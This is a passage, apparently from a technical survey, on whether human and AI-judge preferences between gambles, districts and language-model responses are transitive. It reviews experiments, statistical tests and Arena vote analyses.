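They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles within three sets of five: an updated version of Tversky's, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as film rentals. Of the 54 data sets, 23 satisfied every inequality and only two violated the model significantly, both from the same student. Chance alone would produce two or three significant violations at the 5% level.

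The student with the two significant results had 29 and 46 circular triads, summed over the 20 repetitions. Other students had as many as 55 without significantly violating the mixture model, so counting circular triads did not identify the students whose choices the model couldn't explain.

These results show only that transitive preferences could have produced most of the choices. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) fit Tversky's data with a rule that allows cycles. Under this rule, a person weighs one gamble's higher payoff against its lower chance of winning, and the log odds of choosing the higher payoff fall by a fixed amount with each extra step between the gambles. The table compares participant 1's choices with the predictions of this rule and of a mixture of five preference orders (abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc and eabcd), each held a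 fifth of the time.

| Steps between gambles | Participant 1 took the higher payoff | Cyclic rule | Mixture of five orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% | 80% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 20% |

The two explanations make almost the same predictions, and no realistic number of repetitions in such an experiment would distinguish them by choice proportions alone. But the mixture model is the less plausible of the two for the gambles. The adviser's three meeting places form a triangle, so each of her orders makes sense from some classroom. The gambles lie on a line from high payoff to high chance of winning. In the order c, d, e, a, b, the worst gamble is b, even though b lies between a and c in both payoff and chance. Two of the other orders have the same problem. The mixture model permits these orders, but it is hard to see why anyone would hold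 them.

The conclusion also depends on the statistical method. Ranyard and colleagues use Bayes factors, which compare how well models predict the data and penalise a model for allowing many other results. By this measure, a rule that produces cycles best explains the choices of six of Tversky's eight participants, and for three of them it also violates the triangle inequality. The researchers added four replications, for a total of 116 participants. For some of these people, they could predict from other choices whether the person would be cyclic. A rule that violates weak stochastic transitivity fit best for two thirds of this group. Earlier Bayesian analyses of the four replications, which Ranyard and colleagues review, found strong evidence against the triangle inequality for about a quarter of participants.

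### Using response times

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) consider how long each choice took as well as which option was chosen. People usually decide faster, and make fewer errors, when they prefer one option by a wide margin, so a slow choice is more likely to be a close call and therefore a mistake. If apparent cycles came only from noise, at least some of the choices in each cycle should be slow.

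Their method works as follows:

1. For each pair of options x and y, collect many choices by one person, with the time of each.
2. For every possible time limit, count how often the person chose x within the limit and how often they chose y.
3. If x is at least level with y at every limit, and ahead at some, conclude that the person prefers x.
4. If this settles every pair in a loop and the preferences run in a circle, count the loop as a genuine violation of transitivity.

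To write step 3 as a formula, let S_x be the share of the person's choices between x and y that go to x, and let G_x(t) be the fraction of those choices of x made within time t. Define S_y and G_y(t) in the same way for y. The product S_x × G_x(t) must then never fall below S_y × G_y(t), whatever the time limit t, and must exceed it for at least one t.

The adviser example shows why this test can distinguish a cyclic preference from a changing one. If adjacent options in each day's order are one step apart in her preference, she prefers A to B by one step on Mondays and Fridays, and B to A by two steps on Wednesdays. She chooses A more often, but her average margin between A and B is zero. Her fastest choices are for B, because she prefers it by the larger margin, so the test does not conclude that she prefers A.

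More generally, an option that leads at every time limit must have a positive average margin. If a person gives each option a score, the average margins around any cycle add up to zero, even if the scores change daily. The margins cannot all be positive, so such a person cannot pass the test on every pair in a cycle.

Subjects 26 and 27 in one of the data sets both chose among gambles that ranged from a 29% chance of $500 to a 41% chance of $400. Subject 26 had a cycle with majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, but the response times did not confirm the last of the three preferences, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues classed the cycle as inconclusive. Subject 27 had a cycle with majorities of 65%, 90% and 60%, and the response times confirmed all three preferences.

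They applied the test to two existing experiments. In the first, by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, 60 people each made 960 choices across 20 pairs of gambles. In the second, by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people in a brain scanner chose between five gambles, two at a time, and saw each of the ten possible pairs 20 times.

| Average across participants | Davis-Stober data | Kalenscher data |
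|---|---|---|
| Possible loops that violate weak stochastic transitivity | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| Share of those violations confirmed as nontransitive | 19.2% | 39.6% |
| Loops in which response times settle every preference | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Share of those settled loops that are nontransitive | 19.2% | 13.8% |

The second row gives the share of apparent cycles that were confirmed as genuine, which is about one in five in the first experiment and two in five in the second. The rest could be noise or genuine cycles that the test could not confirm. Confirmed violations make up a much smaller share of all possible loops, roughly 4% in the first experiment and 6% to 8% in the second. People varied widely. In the Kalenscher data, some had no confirmed violations, while for others they made up half of the settled loops.

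Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that nontransitive preferences exist. The mathematical result holds for any noise distribution with an average of zero and any mixture of scores. But it requires that, for a given pair, a wider margin always means a faster choice. If a person hurries on some days but not others, and their preferences also differ between those days, their fastest choices may not show their strongest preferences.

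The result also applies to true probabilities and response-time distributions, which researchers must estimate from a limited number of choices. Subject 27's 60% majority is 12 choices out of 20, and a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. Sampling error could therefore have created some of the confirmed cycles. I would treat the percentages as rough estimates, though they would be hard to explain if every cycle were noise.

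### Asking the same question twice

Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist, objects to testing for transitivity with either weak stochastic transitivity or the triangle inequality, because choice proportions can make transitive preferences look cyclic and cyclic preferences look transitive. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) describes someone who always prefers X to Y to Z, but answers wrongly 10% of the time on the first two pairs and 30% of the time on Z against X. The probabilities of choosing X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X add up to 2.1, which violates the triangle inequality although the preferences are transitive. Another person has a cyclic preference a third of the time, the reverse cycle a third of the time, and the order X, Y, Z otherwise. This person passes both tests, despite having cyclic preferences two thirds of the time.

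Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, requires researchers to ask each question at least twice in the same session. It assumes that true preferences stay fixed during a short session, so a person who gives two different answers has made an error. If the error rate is e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Disagreement on 18% of repeated questions therefore implies an error rate of 10%. With three pairs, there are eight possible patterns of true preference, of which six are orders and two are cycles. Researchers estimate how common each pattern is, along with a separate error rate for each pair, and can then check whether the model fits significantly worse when they set the frequencies of both cycles to zero.

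In *Risky Decision Making* (2016), Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues used this model in an experiment with 100 participants. The original gamble paid $96 with 90% probability and $12 otherwise. An improved version raised half of the $12 outcomes to $14, and a worsened version cut a few of the $96 outcomes to $90. In earlier studies, most students had chosen the worsened version over the improved one, apparently because the way the prizes were listed hid the difference. People's preferences form a cycle if they recognise the better gamble when they compare either version with the original, but not when they compare the two versions directly.

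In the first round of questions, 13 people gave this cyclic pattern with one set of gambles and 17 with a near copy, but only 3 gave it with both. The model estimated that 8% of people truly had the cyclic preference (95% confidence interval 0 to 21%). By the last round, the estimate was 0% (interval 0 to 5%). Only one participant repeated the cycle more often than any other pattern. Most of the cycles in the raw answers were therefore errors.

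The test that Regenwetter and colleagues used assumes that a person's answers are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The experiment also undermines that assumption, because participants chose the worsened gamble over the improved one about 64% of the time in the first round and 47% in the last.

Birnbaum got a different result with the same model in a later experiment, which used sets of gambles that Butler and Pogrebna had designed to produce cycles. In one set, X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5, with each prize equally likely. X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. Anyone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more will therefore have cyclic preferences. Each of the 22 participants answered every question 60 times, twice in each of 30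 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their true preferences had changed. The model can therefore be used to detect cycles as well as to rule them out, and the number found depends heavily on the items.

### What one answer per pair can reveal

Most of this evidence comes from choices between gambles, often ones that researchers designed to produce cycles, so the percentages do not apply to comparisons of AI responses. But the same problem of telling the explanations apart arises in those comparisons. If a benchmark asks each annotator about each pair once, and one annotator chooses response A over B, B over C and C over A, the annotator may have a cyclic preference, may have changed their mind between questions, or may have made a mistake.

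More annotators of the same kind would not settle whether one person's preferences are cyclic. The members of one group could switch at random among the adviser's three orders before each question, while the members of another always have the cyclic preference but answer wrongly a third of the time. In both groups, each answer agrees with the cycle with probability two thirds. Each of the eight possible patterns of answers is also as likely in one group as in the other, with an annotator producing the full cycle 30% of the time and the reverse cycle 4% of the time.

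The right response depends on the explanation. If the cycle is a mistake, repeating the questions and taking the majority answer will usually remove it. If the annotator's order changes over time, as Regenwetter and colleagues suggest, a ranking collected in one sitting can be accurate that day but wrong a week later. If the preferences are truly cyclic, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude for some people, asking again will only confirm the cycle, and any ranking the annotator gives will contradict at least one of their preferences.

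A benchmark could estimate its error rates by repeating some questions within a session. Response times could also help, but they are harder to interpret for text than for gambles, because a long text takes longer to read even when the preference is clear. Without either kind of data, a benchmark cannot use its votes to test whether an annotator's cycles are mistakes or preferences, so it has to assume one or the other when deciding whether to discard them.

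## Judgments that change with the pair being compared

An annotator's preferences can form a cycle because each pair of responses draws attention to a different quality. This can happen even when the annotator makes no mistake, does not change their mind and wants the same things from every response. In such context-dependent judgments, the annotator's criterion, or the attention they pay to it, changes with the pair shown. Tversky's students judged this way when they overlooked small differences in the chance of winning but acted on a large one.

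### Three criteria and a cycle

Suppose an annotator cares equally about accuracy, brevity and tone, and would score three responses out of ten as follows.

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 4 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 6 | 19 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 8 | 18 |

Weighing all three qualities gives the order A, B, C. But the annotator sees two responses at a time and goes by the most visible difference:

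- A and B differ most in accuracy, by 5 points, so A wins.
- B and C differ most in brevity, by 5 points, so B wins.
- C and A differ most in tone, by 4 points, so C wins, although A is 3 points better on both of the other qualities.

The annotator's three answers form a cycle, and repeating the questions would produce it again. The annotator's values still contain an order, which is A, B, C, and a reward model that ranks the responses this way has learned it. But the rankings B, C, A and C, A, B match the three answers equally well, so tau can't be used to identify the right one.

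With this rule, a cycle needs at least three criteria. If accuracy decided both A over B and B over C, A's lead over C in accuracy would be the sum of those two leads. No other difference between A and C could be as large, so A would also beat C. A different criterion must therefore decide each pair in the cycle. Tversky's gambles varied on only two criteria, but the students in his experiment followed a different rule.

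Context creates a majority cycle only if it changes the winner of some pair, as it does here for A and C. If the majorities would otherwise follow an order, changing only their sizes leaves that order intact.

### The salient-feature model

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, turn this kind of rule into a model of probabilities:

log odds of A over B = sum of w_k × (A's value on feature k − B's value on feature k), over the features that are salient for A and B.

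The weight w_k is the importance of feature k. If every feature counts in every pair, each item's weighted total is its score, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Bower and Balzano propose that the salient features are the t features on which the two items differ most. In the example, with t = 1 and a weight of 0.2 per point, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% and C beats A 69%. The cycle remains at t = 2. At t = 3 the order is again A, B, C, and A beats C 60% of the time.

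Bower and Balzano tested the model on 5,150 human judgments of which of two US legislative districts was more compact. In one triplet, district A beat B every time and B beat C 67% of the time, but A beat C only 70% of the time. They explain this by saying that A's outline differs from the others in an obvious way, whereas B and C look alike, so people have to consider everything. Of 48 such triplets, 17 violated strong stochastic transitivity and 3 violated the moderate version. None violated the weak version, so the data contained distorted margins but no majority cycle.

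The percentages for those three districts don't prove that anyone switched criteria. They would also arise if 67% of people ranked the districts A, B, C, 30% ranked them C, A, B and 3% ranked them A, C, B. Rankings of several districts at once provide more direct evidence. Twenty pairs appeared in both the rankings and the pairwise data, and in four of them the district that won most of the direct comparisons usually ranked below the other. Sampling error could account for some of these. The salient-feature model also predicted the rankings better than the ordinary version on six of seven test sets, with an average tau of 0.42 against 0.06 on one of them. The two models did about equally well on a second data set, of shoe photographs.

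Judgments of text show signs of the same behaviour. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) gives cases where people's ratings of single responses disagreed with side-by-side choices. The explanations for the choices focused on differences between the two responses, such as one being "a bit unnatural" compared with the other.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four AI judges in a controlled experiment. They took the response that a judge had rejected, rewrote it to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the judge evaluate the responses again. The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when they compared pairs, but in only 9% when they scored each response separately. Presentation order doesn't explain the switches, because the researchers combined the verdicts from both orders.

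Side-by-side comparison can still work better than scoring. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with a constructed order of quality, while scores from a detailed marking scheme had an average of 0.15. But because the test had a built-in order, it provides little evidence about responses that are each better in different ways.

### Close differences and hidden differences

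In the salient-feature model, a person ignores some qualities completely. Xing proposes a model in which attention scales the whole difference in value:

log odds of A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B).

The values are those the annotator would assign after considering everything relevant. Attention is a nonnegative multiplier that can vary from pair to pair. The default is a leaning that doesn't depend on how much the values differ, such as a tendency to pick the first response. Xing bases the formula on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people investigate a choice only as far as the benefit justifies the effort. Attention is lower when the information takes more effort to acquire.

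A comparison can therefore be hard either because the responses are close in value or because annotators tend to miss the difference. If two responses differ in value by 0.2 and attention is 1, the log odds are 0.2 and the better response gets 55% of the votes. If they differ by 2 but attention is only 0.1, the better response still gets 55%. This might happen when one of two fluent medical answers contains a dangerous error in a dose that few annotators check. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the two responses nearly equal scores in both cases, which is harmless when their values are close but dangerous when annotators have missed a large difference.

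More votes would give a more precise estimate of the 55% but wouldn't separate the two cases, because the votes depend only on the product of attention and value. Hidden differences also make votes less informative. In Xing's lower bound, the number of votes needed to find the better response is proportional to 1/(attention² × difference²), so halving attention quadruples the number of votes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors and inconsistencies had a relatively low weight in annotators' overall scores. We would expect this if such errors are hard to spot, but the annotators may also have cared less about them.

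Response times can help distinguish a small difference between two options from one that doesn't show in the choices. Xing analyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried only 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the time it took carried 0.035 bits. Average times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. The task had known right answers. With text, reading time complicates this measurement, as it does the response-time method for detecting cyclic preferences.

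### When uneven attention can create a cycle

If the default is zero, uneven attention cannot create a majority cycle. Attention multiplies the difference in value by a positive number, which never changes its sign, so every majority favours the better response. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) describes the equivalent model in economics, which divides the difference in value by the difficulty of the comparison. Choice probabilities fit that model if and only if they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so difficulty alone can explain any set of margins whose majorities form an order.

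A default can reverse a majority, and combined with uneven attention it can produce a cycle. Suppose A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0, while polished writing adds 0, 0.5 and 1 to their appeal however closely the annotator reads. If attention, which scales the difference in value, is 1 for every pair, the log odds are 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 1 for A over C, which gives the order A, B, C. If attention falls to 0.25 for A and C, perhaps because they approach the question so differently that C's errors are hard to see, the log odds of A over C become 0.25 × 2 − 1, or −0.5. Each response then wins one comparison with 62% of the vote. The cycle requires both effects, since uneven attention alone would change only the margins and polish alone would only shift the scores.

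When researchers pool votes, differences in taste can look like difficulty in comparing the options. In one of Si's examples, KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat beat Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. The last comparison seems unusually hard, but the figures also fit a population in which everyone chooses consistently and 39% put Fruit Snacks first. In this experiment and another on image similarity, Si found that mixed tastes explained the choices better than difficulty did. This matters for cycles because mixed tastes can produce them through the Condorcet paradox.

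### Votes between similar AI models

If people judge a pair by its differences, two nearly identical options should be easy to tell apart whenever one is slightly better, because everything they share drops out. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 language models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They gave each model a Bradley-Terry score but multiplied the score difference by a factor k that depended on how the two models were related:

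log odds of A over B = k × (s_A − s_B).

k is 1 for unrelated models. Bakshi and colleagues estimated it at 1.37 for versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes within one generation (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same lab (1.01 to 1.19). A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B, a smaller model of the same generation, in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, but their results against other models imply 60.3%.

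The factor stayed above 1 in a long series of checks, though its size varied.

| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, without ties | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as half a win for each model | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Separate parameters for ties | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| English prompts only | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| New scores for every model each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
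| Without each model's first four weeks | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 135,634 newer votes, from 2025 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

The weekly scores control for the possibility that related models met their opponents at different times. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a factor of 0.99, so sharing a launch period does not produce the effect. The 2025 votes depart from Bradley-Terry when the three relations are tested together (p = 0.004), but there are too few votes to draw a conclusion about each relation separately. Similar wording also predicted more decisive votes, and it accounted for nearly all of the family effect in the 2025 data but not in the 2024 data.

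The cause of this pattern is less certain. Bakshi and colleagues show that correlated noise would produce it. If a voter's impression of each model is its score plus random variation, and similar models vary together, much of the variation cancels when the voter compares them. A correlation of 0.47 would give the factor of 1.37. But the pattern could also arise because voters differ in their taste for qualities that related models share, and Arena data can't separate the two explanations.

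The result goes against a simple prediction from Xing's model, that votes between near-copies should be less decisive because near-copies are hard to tell apart. Ties may partly explain this, since the main estimate leaves them out. Voters declared a tie in 44% of contests between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models, so some hidden differences may have ended up as ties.

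Multiplying a score difference by a positive factor changes the margin but not the winner, so it cannot create a majority cycle. Suppose A and B are versions of one model, C is unrelated, and their scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The log odds are 1.37 × 0.2, or 0.27, for A over B, 0.30 for B over C and 0.50 for A over C. The majorities still follow the order A, B, C, but the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.07 instead of zero. Votes between related models could therefore contribute to the cyclic component that Xing detects in Arena votes.

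When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for family relations between models, the leaderboard order barely changed. Its rank correlation with the original order was 0.9999, and no two related versions or sizes swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so the correction had little effect on the scores. The correction matters more for predicting a single matchup, such as whether a new version will beat the old one. On held-out 2024 votes, the uncorrected log odds between related models were about 9% too close to zero. But a correction learned from the 2024 votes did not reliably improve the predicted odds for the 2025 models.

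### Adding a near-copy to the choice

Arena shows two responses at a time, so we can't tell from its votes how choices would change if a near-copy of one response were added. In a standard example from economics, commuters choose between a car and a red bus, and then a blue bus is added that differs only in color. We would expect the blue bus to take passengers mostly from the red bus. Luce's choice axiom, which implies the Bradley-Terry model for pairs, instead requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay the same.

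Bakshi and colleagues tested the axiom with AI judges. Eight language models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four judges picked the best answer from menus of two or three, making 138,400 judgments. The main test compared two three-answer menus that both included an answer S and an unrelated answer T. The third answer came from a model closely related to S's model in one menu, and from an unrelated model of similar strength in the other. The log odds of choosing T over S were 0.10 higher on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16) in the menu with the related model's answer, a difference that would turn even odds into about 1.1 to 1.

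Within individual prompts, the average shift was only 0.03, with an interval that included zero, though two of the four judges showed a clear effect. Some of the pooled shift probably came from related models doing well or badly on the same prompts. If human annotators choose in the same way, a response will score lower on a benchmark that counts first choices from a menu when the menu also contains a near-copy of that response. But a shift in first choices is not a majority cycle, because each pairwise majority depends only on the votes between two responses.

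The nested logit, a standard model of this near-copy effect, also rules out majority cycles in pairwise choices. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) shows that it belongs to a class of models that satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. The class also includes Tversky's elimination by aspects, in which people discard options that lack a desired feature, so attending to one feature at a time doesn't always lead to cycles. It did in the earlier example because which feature counted depended on the size of the difference, not on the feature's importance.

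### Presentation order and ties

Presentation order also influences judgments, separately from which responses are paired. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions, more than chance would explain. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which chance could explain. Human annotators may have a similar bias. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the item labelled A won between 52.8% and 70.0% of comparisons, depending on the annotator, although better items in that position could also have raised the figures.

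A preference for the first position can create a majority cycle if each pair always appears in the same order. Suppose responses A, B and C are equally good, and annotators see A before B, B before C, and C before A. Each response then wins the comparison in which it comes first. Showing every pair equally often in both orders removes this cycle. If one response is better, it still gets more than half of the combined votes, but by a smaller margin. Balancing the order does not remove the cycle in the accuracy, brevity and tone example, because the most visible difference is the same in either order.

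Ties also differ from context-dependent judgments, and they are poor evidence that two models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30% to 40% of votes in three Arena data sets were ties. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, but hardly depended on how close the two models' ratings were. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings slightly improved predictions of later votes on all three data sets for three rating systems, including Bradley-Terry, and on two data sets for a fourth.

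The usual ways of handling ties change margins without changing winners. If 40% of voters prefer A, 30% prefer B and 30% declare a tie, dropping the ties gives A a 57% share, and counting each as half a win gives 55%. A is ahead either way, so neither method can create a majority cycle. Forcing annotators to choose is riskier, because those who see no difference may choose by position or some irrelevant feature instead of at random. If that produces a cycle, collecting more votes will make the cycle look more certain.

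## Cycles in pooled votes on AI outputs

In the Condorcet paradox, three annotators each have a consistent ranking, but their pooled votes produce a majority cycle. The table shows each annotator's votes on responses A, B and C.

| Annotator | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A, 2–1 | B, 2–1 | C, 2–1 |

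A reward model could match any one of these annotators perfectly, but it can agree with at most five of their nine pooled votes. Adding more annotators won't help if the three rankings are equally common in the population, because the majority on each pair then settles at 67%.

### Pooling over prompts

Pooling votes over prompts can also produce a cycle, even when people agree completely. Suppose A, B and C are now chatbots, and a third of the prompts ask for code, a third for stories and a third for facts. Everyone ranks the chatbots A, B, C for code, B, C, A for stories and C, A, B for facts. Over all prompts, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. A reward model that reproduces these rankings has a tau of 1 on every prompt, yet no single ranking of the chatbots agrees with all three pooled majorities.

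Researchers normally define a preference between AI systems as an average over prompts, as the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) does, so the result depends on the mix of prompts. The cycle lasts as long as each kind of prompt makes up less than half of the total. If coding grows to 60% and the other two shrink to 20% each, the majorities follow the order A, B, C. On Arena, where visitors write their own prompts, a cycle could appear or vanish because visitors' interests change, even if the chatbots and everyone's tastes stay the same.

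### How likely a cycle is in theory

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can represent the majority preferences among a set of responses if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Representing them only requires that, in each pair, the response most people prefer gets the higher score, regardless of the size of the majority. The theorem assumes that no pair is tied, so majorities without a cycle form an order that scores can follow.

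How often the condition holds depends on how preferences vary between people. Liu and colleagues assume that each annotator has a strict ranking of all n responses, drawn independently of everyone else's. In their first version, known as impartial culture, all possible rankings are equally likely. With at least three annotators, they prove that

probability of a cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ × e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows.

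With three annotators, a majority cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. Three people can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these give a cycle. Under impartial culture, where each annotator's ranking is drawn independently and all rankings are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is therefore 5.6%. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, and the chance that at least one group is cyclic is 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%. With 99 responses, it is 85%. The chance of a cycle anywhere among the responses is higher than these figures, because a cycle can also link responses from different groups.

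The second version uses the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a response as first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The exponential bound still holds if all the weights lie between two fixed limits, but the constants depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

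That result is weaker evidence about human preferences than it appears. Under the Luce model, the probability that an annotator ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Majorities in the whole population therefore follow the order of the weights, and cycles arise only because panels are small. If three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three annotators produces a cycle 2.5% of the time, but the majorities of a very large panel almost certainly follow the order. Under impartial culture, every pair splits evenly in the population, so there are no majority preferences for a reward model to represent. Neither assumption describes a population like the one in the Condorcet example, whose majorities stay cyclic however many people vote.

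Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation that does include such populations. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and about 6% of all the ways to divide a population among those rankings give a cycle. But this figure is based on every division being equally likely, and real populations probably lean towards some shared order.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option by majority. Unless there are ties, an election without one must contain a cycle. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. Under impartial culture with a large electorate, 8.8% of three-candidate elections and 17.5% of four-candidate elections would have no Condorcet winner. Impartial culture evidently exaggerates how evenly real voters split.

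Online polls are probably a better comparison for annotation than the elections, because they have fewer voters and more options. *BallotRank* covers 22,309 online polls, of which only 73.6% have a Condorcet winner. Ties, which are common in small groups, may explain some of the polls without one. A poll with a winner can still contain a cycle among the losing options, so these figures don't directly measure how often cycles occur.

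The exponential bound is also weak for only four responses, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few. The bound could matter more during training, when a chatbot may generate thousands of responses to choose from, but people never vote on most of those.

### The test on Arena votes

Xing looked for a cyclic component in real votes, using a public set of 57,477 Arena battles between 64 language models. He dropped ties, which were 31% of the battles, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. He then took the largest group of models connected by those pairs. This left 32 models and 15,001 votes, covering 74 of the 496 possible pairs, or about 15%.

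Xing estimated the log odds for each pair after adding half a win to each side, which avoids infinite values when one model wins every battle. He then applied the Hodge decomposition, weighting each pair by its number of votes. The cyclic share of the energy was 4.2%.

This cyclic share, like any other, has to be compared with the share that sampling noise alone would produce. The log odds on the 74 pairs can vary in 43 cyclic directions, and sampling error affects all of them. The pairs average about 200 votes each, and at that count the observed win rate between evenly matched models has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Votes from people who followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly would therefore still show some cyclic energy.

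Xing answered it with a parametric bootstrap, a simulation of what the votes would look like if the model were true:

1. Fit Bradley-Terry scores to the actual votes.
2. Calculate each pair's win probability from those scores, and simulate as many votes for the pair as it really received.
3. Compute the cyclic share of the simulated votes.
4. Repeat the simulation 2,000 times, and count how often the simulated share is at least as high as the real one.

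The simulated share averaged 2.5%, exceeded 3.5% only one time in twenty, and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008), which is evidence that Bradley-Terry scores did not generate these votes. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fitted scores with a model that gives each pair its own win rate, led to the same conclusion (p = 0.007).

The departure is small, however. Xing measures it by the information lost when the best-fitting scores replace the observed win rates, and finds a loss of 0.0034 bits per comparison. A fair coin toss carries one bit. Part of the loss is sampling error, and his rough correction leaves 0.0013 bits. Between closely matched models, a loss of that size means the predicted win rates are off by about 2 percentage points.

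The evidence for the result is the total excess over many loops, not any single cycle. Xing summed the log odds around each triangle of models, and the largest sum was about 3 standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable given how many triangles he examined.

The finding holds when the minimum number of votes per pair changes, but it weakens when ties are counted. The p-value is again 0.008 with a minimum of 200 votes, and it is 0.046 with a minimum of 50. If ties count as half a win for each model, the p-value rises to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the excess is no longer significant when sparsely compared pairs are also included. Xing suggests that ties dilute the signal because they pull every log odds towards zero. Even so, the evidence is not overwhelming, because the result depends on how ties are treated and they make up almost a third of the battles.

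The test also doesn't show what causes the cyclic component. Uneven attention would produce one, but so would pooling votes over prompts or over people with different tastes, as Xing acknowledges. The unusually decisive votes that Bakshi and colleagues found between related models could also contribute. Above all, the test shows only that the sizes of the majorities don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. The majorities could still rank the AI models in a perfect order, without any cycles.

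Proving that the majorities are transitive would require a different test. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that most tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a failure to find any may only mean that there were too few votes. His test instead assumes that transitivity fails. It measures how poorly the votes on every three items fit a violation, and declares the majorities transitive only if the fit is poor enough for every triple. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60% of the vote, the test needs about 105 votes per pair to confirm transitivity at the 5% level. With 55% majorities, it needs about 420. It also requires the same number of votes on every pair, so it can't yet be applied to Arena, where many pairs have few votes or none.

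### Majority cycles between AI systems

In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) directly checked the majorities in seven sets of human votes on AI systems. They wanted to know which assumptions an algorithm could safely make to find the best model cheaply.

| Human votes | Majorities transitive? | Beats every other model |
|---|---|---|
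| Arena, text | Yes | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Arena, web search | Yes | Perplexity Reasoning Pro |
| Arena, questions about images | No | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp |
| Arena, image generation | No | Model A (anonymised) |
| Arena, older chatbot conversations | No | GPT-4 |
| TigerLab, video generation | No | Stable Video Diffusion |
| TigerLab, image generation | Yes | Playground v2.5 |

Transitivity failed in four of the seven sets, but every set had a Condorcet winner. In the votes on questions about images, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. A developer who wants only the best model can ignore this cycle, because Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat all three.

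Some of these cycles may be noise. Among the eight image generators on Arena, B beat D with 52% of the vote, D beat C with 52%, and C beat B with 51%. A 52% majority needs about 2,500 votes to be two standard errors above an even split, and a 51% majority needs about 10,000. Gharat and colleagues provide no noise baseline. For the last three data sets in the table, they required only one comparison per pair of models, and with so few votes we would expect cycles even if the true preferences had none. The rate of four out of seven is therefore unreliable.

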